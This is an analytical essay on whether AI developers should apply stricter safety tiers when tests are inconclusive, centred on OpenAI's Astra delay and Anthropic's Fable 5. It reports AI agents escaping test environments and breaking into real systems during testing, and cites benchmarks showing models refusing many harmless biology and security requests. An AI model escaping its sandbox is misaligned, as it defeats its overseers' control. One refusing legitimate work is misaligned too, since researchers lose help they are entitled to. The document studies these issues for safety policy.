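OpenAI's restraint over Astra may have owed more to the Hugging Face breach than to its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from test environments by OpenAI's agents in three weeks. An unnamed source cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributed to the breach a broader shift in how the laboratories think about safe scaling. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny and had a lot to gain from visible caution. It was also already rebuilding its research systems, which made stricter controls for Astra easier to add.

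OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, but it also said that the breach had underscored how urgent they were. Even OpenAI could hardly tell how much the breach influenced the safeguards.

In a roughly comparable case, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke into real systems during tests, but it told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A breach alone was therefore not enough to make a leading developer stop work. The difference may be that OpenAI had a framework with a Critical threshold in cybersecurity and a model that might have crossed it, but the severity of OpenAI's breach or the quality of Anthropic's guardrails could also explain it.

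The breach explains the two-week halt well but the measures of 7 August less well. Those measures applied specifically to Astra, which was not involved in the breach, and began the day after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. The framework probably determined which model OpenAI restricted and when, while the breach made the company willing to accept the drawbacks.

### How few cases there are

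Developers have seldom had to decide about a threshold whose safeguards were not ready.

| Model and threshold | State of the next tier | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, upper weapons threshold | ASL-4 undefined | Found the models below it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse ready, those against misalignment not | Applied the first and read its rule as not requiring the second |
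| Astra, Critical in biology | Not specified | Found the model below it |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Not specified | Held back work until it had safeguards it considered sufficient |

Three of the four rows fit the hypothesis, but in two of those the developer found that the model was below the threshold, which may have been correct. A model below a threshold should stay in the lower tier whether or not the higher tier's safeguards exist. In the other two cases, both about cybersecurity, OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It went ahead with GPT-5.3-Codex even though it lacked some of the higher tier's safeguards, but it waited with Astra. One of these cases fits the hypothesis and the other does not, and both come from the same company, so they cannot establish a rule about developers in general.

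Cases where the safeguards were ready in time can be misleading too, because developers build safeguards when they expect to need them. A company that would always honour its default will therefore usually have the next tier ready, and its record will look the same as that of a company that honours the default only when it is ready. The default can also prompt a company to prepare, and Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers it needed for ASL-3. The difference between the two kinds of company shows only when a forecast fails and the safeguards are not ready.

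Astra came close to that. OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical, but hadn't done so when the results arrived. Constantin also reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model behind the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had underestimated it. But the repairs after that breach gave the company a few weeks' head start on the safeguards Astra needed.

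Biology could provide a cleaner test of whether the default holds. OpenAI has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists and is developing four scenarios to help it choose Critical safeguards. If a model passes the warning levels before that work is done, OpenAI will have to decide whether to stop, possibly without the pressure of a recent breach.

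## Arguments for and against defaulting to the higher tier

Whether OpenAI should stop work on a model that might be Critical in biology depends on whether a developer ought to pay for protection against a danger that nobody has confirmed. The case for a default has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Missing a dangerous model costs far more than protecting a harmless one.
2. The developer holds the evidence and controls the testing.
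3. Doubt about a model should therefore count against the developer.

### Unequal costs

Suppose the higher tier imposes a burden of 1 unit for a given model, counting staff, computing and inconvenience to users. If the model is dangerous and has only ordinary safeguards, the expected harm is 50 units, and the higher tier would prevent 80 per cent of it. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the higher tier prevents 0.8 × 50 × p = 40p units of harm on average. This exceeds the burden when p is above 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.

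A rule-in policy would leave a model with a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous in the ordinary tier, because nobody would say it has passed the threshold. Protecting the model is still worth the money.

Heron is well above this break-even probability. If every size of gain seemed equally likely before the trial, the results leave about a 17 per cent chance that its true gain is 25 points or more. The higher tier would then prevent 6.8 units of harm on average, for 1 unit of cost. But if the safeguards cost 10 units, the break-even probability would be 25 per cent, and Heron should stay in the ordinary tier. Unequal costs therefore support a default whose standard of proof depends on what the tier's safeguards cost, so the standard for classifiers should differ from the standard for a halt to development.

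The argument's weak point is the figure of 50. It could represent a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe with 50,000 units of harm, and nobody knows either number to within a factor of ten. If the catastrophe is bad enough, every model belongs in the higher tier under this argument, even one with very limited abilities.

One way to limit the argument is to ask how much risk society accepts elsewhere. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, cite a survey of other industries in which the highest tolerated rate of accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They also cite research that puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 per cent a year. An unprotected model that doubled this risk would add 1 percentage point, so a developer would have to be 99 per cent sure that its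 model would not do this to stay within even the most lenient limit.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues very tentatively suggest a limit for ASL-3 that is a hundred times stricter than the one for ASL-4. On the same assumptions, the developer would need to be at least 99.99 per cent sure. No current test of a model's abilities could justify that much confidence, so if developers needed it to leave the default, the default would in practice be permanent.

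### Who holds the evidence

A developer could act on the calculation without a default clause, by estimating p for each model and applying the higher tier whenever the estimate exceeded 2.5 per cent. But the developer would have a financial interest in keeping the estimate low.

The developer also controls what goes into the estimate. It chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and usually gives outsiders only the version with safeguards. Under a rule-in policy, a developer that tests badly finds little and keeps its model in the ordinary tier. Defaulting to the higher tier penalizes bad testing, because the developer must apply the stricter safeguards unless its tests can justify the ordinary tier.

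It is fair to require a developer to prove what its model can't do, but much less fair to require it to prove that its users mean no harm. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm, and those in its case studies were working scientists.

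A default also lets the developer judge its own proof that the lower tier is enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the "strong argument" that replaced Anthropic's fixed tiers: "They decide what is a good argument." He thinks the tiers were valuable to outsiders mainly because they constrained the company, or at least made it admit when it broke a commitment. That is a good argument for a written default, but Anthropic's officers also judged the proof required under the old tiers, so the tiers never constrained the company much.

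The developer's control of the evidence is at least as good an argument for outside verification as for defaulting to the higher tier. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted external auditors to check individual test results as well as methods from ASL-3 onwards. But an auditor might also be unsure about Heron, and the policy would still need a rule for that case.

### Biologists and security researchers

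Counting doubt against the developer also burdens its customers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured that burden in protein design. It used 47 sets of three matched requests, which keep the task the same and change the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human protein, to a tuberculosis protein, or to a bacterial toxin. It also included 15 separate requests that were plainly harmful.

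| Model | Refusals, harmless target | Refusals, dual-use target | Refusals, plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

These are large burdens for a legitimate scientist, and larger still for one who uses AI to run a sequence of tasks, because a single refusal can stop the sequence. If each of ten steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of a wrong refusal, about 40 per cent of runs would fail.

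But the tier alone doesn't determine how often a model wrongly refuses requests. Anthropic had both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 under ASL-3, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in risky biology. Wrong refusals still more than doubled, with no gain on the dual-use requests because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. The difference must come from how Anthropic built or tuned its safeguards.

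Grok's results suggest that a developer can refuse plainly harmful requests and still serve nearly all harmless ones. They don't show that Grok's safeguards are as good as Anthropic's, because Weidener and colleagues tested only direct requests and not jailbreaks, which a broad filter may be better at stopping.

Safeguards also hinder some scientists more than others. Marshall and colleagues tested 144 harmless prompts from across biology, and Opus 4.7 refused only 21 per cent of them, mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones. They also found that Google had made Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter between May and July. Its refusals of risky prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology, but the model's refusals of risky prompts fell from 67 to 52 per cent over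 the same period, so a model's protection can evidently weaken while its label stays the same.

Some filters block legitimate researchers while letting hazardous requests through. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on routine tasks from published research and on invented tasks with a concealed hazard. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks. Most refusals came from filters that seemed to react to wording. A request to design a molecule that binds cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do, may set off such a filter, while a request to manufacture a toxin can get through if only an attached data file identifies the toxin.

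Wintermute and colleagues' results cast doubt on the calculation's assumption that the safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the harm, although they deliberately hid the hazards and don't claim that every routine task is perfectly safe. If the safeguards prevent only 20 per cent, the break-even probability rises from 2.5 to 10 per cent. Heron, at 17 per cent, would still belong in the higher tier, but by a much smaller margin.

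Security researchers have similar complaints about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic made these safeguards broader than it wanted so that it could release the model sooner, and reported that they trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate for specialists could be much higher. If security researchers accounted for 2 per cent of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and still trigger in fewer than 5 per cent overall.

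Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model rejected even "reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to get the weaker model, though AIChief also quotes him calling the caution understandable at this stage. Blocking security specialists can reduce safety as well as convenience because the same tools help defenders and attackers, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

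Fable 5 is only partly an example of defaulting to the higher tier, because Anthropic had already concluded that models of its class posed significant risks. But Anthropic did broaden its biology safeguards because of uncertainty. It had long blocked a narrow set of weapons questions and was "no longer certain" that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

The best reply is that a developer can reduce these drawbacks without moving the model down a tier. Fable's users get an answer from a weaker model when they might otherwise have been refused, and Anthropic has planned fuller access for vetted biologists and security teams. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. Claude Opus 5 also passes cybersecurity requests to another model less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another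 Opus*. However, a new classifier that Anthropic added when it redeployed Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

The way a company applies a restriction can matter more than the number of people affected. Fable 5 at first had limits that users could not see on some work on developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but the company later made them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

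The burden on users is therefore mainly an objection to how developers set the consequence. It rules out the default itself only if every workable version of the tier imposes a burden greater than the harm it prevents, which for Heron would mean more than 6.8 units.

### Less reason to keep testing

A developer that has accepted the higher tier can save money by no longer checking whether the model belongs there. Mowshowitz sees an example in Anthropic, which stopped checking for autonomy as a separate danger because it now assumes its models have it.

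With the invented figures, a perfect study of Heron would have an 83 per cent chance of showing that the safeguards were unnecessary. Dropping them would save 1 unit, so the study is worth about 0.83 units. But if users bear nine-tenths of the cost of the safeguards, the study is worth only about 0.08 units to the developer, and the developer probably won't pay for it.

Under a rule-in policy, the same study would be worth far more to society because Heron would be unprotected. The study would have a 17 per cent chance of discovering a danger that the higher tier could reduce at a net saving of 39 units, so it would be worth about 6.6 units. Yet the developer would have even less reason to run it. A default weakens the incentive to test mainly in cases where ignorance does less damage.

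Testing doesn't always end when a developer accepts the higher tier. Anthropic, for example, supported a large laboratory trial of novices in the summer of 2025, after activating ASL-3.

Part of this objection counts against the default itself, because any rule that protects people without proof makes proof less urgent. The rest concerns what the default requires developers to do, which a developer could fix by requiring a new attempt to settle the question every six months, for example, while the default applies.

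### A label that persuades fewer people

Anthropic had planned to take the evidence to governments and other companies when a model reached a threshold, and to urge them to act too. A precautionary designation is weak support for that request, because a minister can reasonably ask why everyone should pay for safeguards that the developer itself isn't sure are necessary.

But the uncertainty came from the tests. Without a default, Anthropic would have had the same ambiguous results and a model lacking the higher tier's safeguards. A precautionary designation also doesn't prevent a later finding. OpenAI went from a precautionary designation to a finding on Astra in under four weeks.

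Defaulting to the higher tier could also make warnings less effective. If a company must prove that a model is dangerous before it can justify safeguards, its cautious staff have a strong reason to collect proof, and people have reason to take it seriously when the company announces that a model has passed the threshold. People may stop paying attention if the company announces precautions for every flagship model.

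Developers could recover much of the signal by publishing a probability alongside the tier. A government learns a good deal more from "We think there is a 17 per cent chance that Heron passes the threshold" than from "we are treating Heron as though it does", and it can then apply its own estimate of the costs. The loss of signal is only a weak argument against the default, because it results mostly from how developers report their precautions.

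### When every new model falls under the default

Once models pass all the easy tests, a developer can't clear any of them quickly, so a rule meant for doubtful cases applies to every model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's current policy as calling for ASL-3 protections on essentially all its models from now on.

The refusal data suggest that Anthropic was still sorting the models it already offered into different tiers. Most of the Claude Opus and Sonnet models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused more than 90 per cent of risky biology prompts, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41 per cent and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28 per cent. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's use of ASL-3 on its most capable models.

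Even a default that applies the higher tier to every new model can be worth keeping. Suppose the safeguards impose one unit of burden per model and prevent 40 units of harm from a dangerous one. If one model in 20 is dangerous, the default imposes 20 units of burden to prevent 40 units of harm. If only one in 100 is dangerous, it imposes 100 units to prevent the same 40, and the developer should look for a better rule. In practice, the burden per model falls as developers reuse their safeguards, so the default can be worth keeping even with more false alarms than this example suggests.

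The strongest objection to the default itself is that once the tests stop clearing models, it applies to every new model regardless of that model's particular characteristics. A developer in that position might as well require the safeguards for every frontier model and spend its testing budget on the next threshold up. That works for ASL-3, whose safeguards already exist. But if the tests for the next threshold also stop clearing models, and nobody has built the safeguards for it, the same default could halt every new model at once.

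### Less careful competitors

Competition matters most when a developer halts. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the world could end up "less safe". The others would gain customers and influence, and the public would face much the same danger.

Refusal tests give this some support. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts in BioTIER, or 95.2 per cent. A person whom Claude refuses can ask another model, a problem Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". If nine in ten attackers could switch to an equally useful model, Heron's safeguards would prevent 8 per cent of the harm instead of 80. The break-even probability would then rise to 25 per cent, which would put Heron in the ordinary tier.

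This argument depends heavily on the words "equally useful". Marshall and colleagues checked whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was accurate or complete. They also note that models with public weights are improving but still trail the leading closed models. The first model to reach a dangerous capability has no equal substitute, so defaulting to the higher tier protects most at the frontier and less as other models catch up. Clauses that let a developer adjust to its competitors are meant to account for this.

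The objection got its most publicity in June 2026, when about 100 security leaders demanded that the US government reverse its ban on Fable 5. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with GLM-5.2 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). In biology, at least, GLM-5.2 would be a poor substitute, since it refused only a third of BioTIER's risky prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95 per cent. But the ban took Fable 5 off the market, whereas a model placed in the higher tier usually stays on sale with restrictions.

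So the strength of the objection depends on what happens when a company defaults to the higher tier. Anthropic described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable, without giving a figure, and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra used about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored. A leading company can absorb costs like these, but it may not be able to withstand a long halt while it tries to develop safeguards that no single company can build.

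A strict company can also influence others to adopt similar measures. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later built classifiers like those in ASL-3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put more pressure on its rivals by acting alone than it does by recommending rules for everyone. The evidence for this influence is mixed, because no rival adopted a general default clause.

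A default that bound every developer would largely answer the objection, at least in the countries that enforced it. Someone would also have to judge the developers' arguments. Mowshowitz asks whether people who trust Anthropic to assess its own arguments would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to assess theirs. He concedes that letting a government decide has its own danger, since one that could veto any release could use that power to extract whatever else it wanted.
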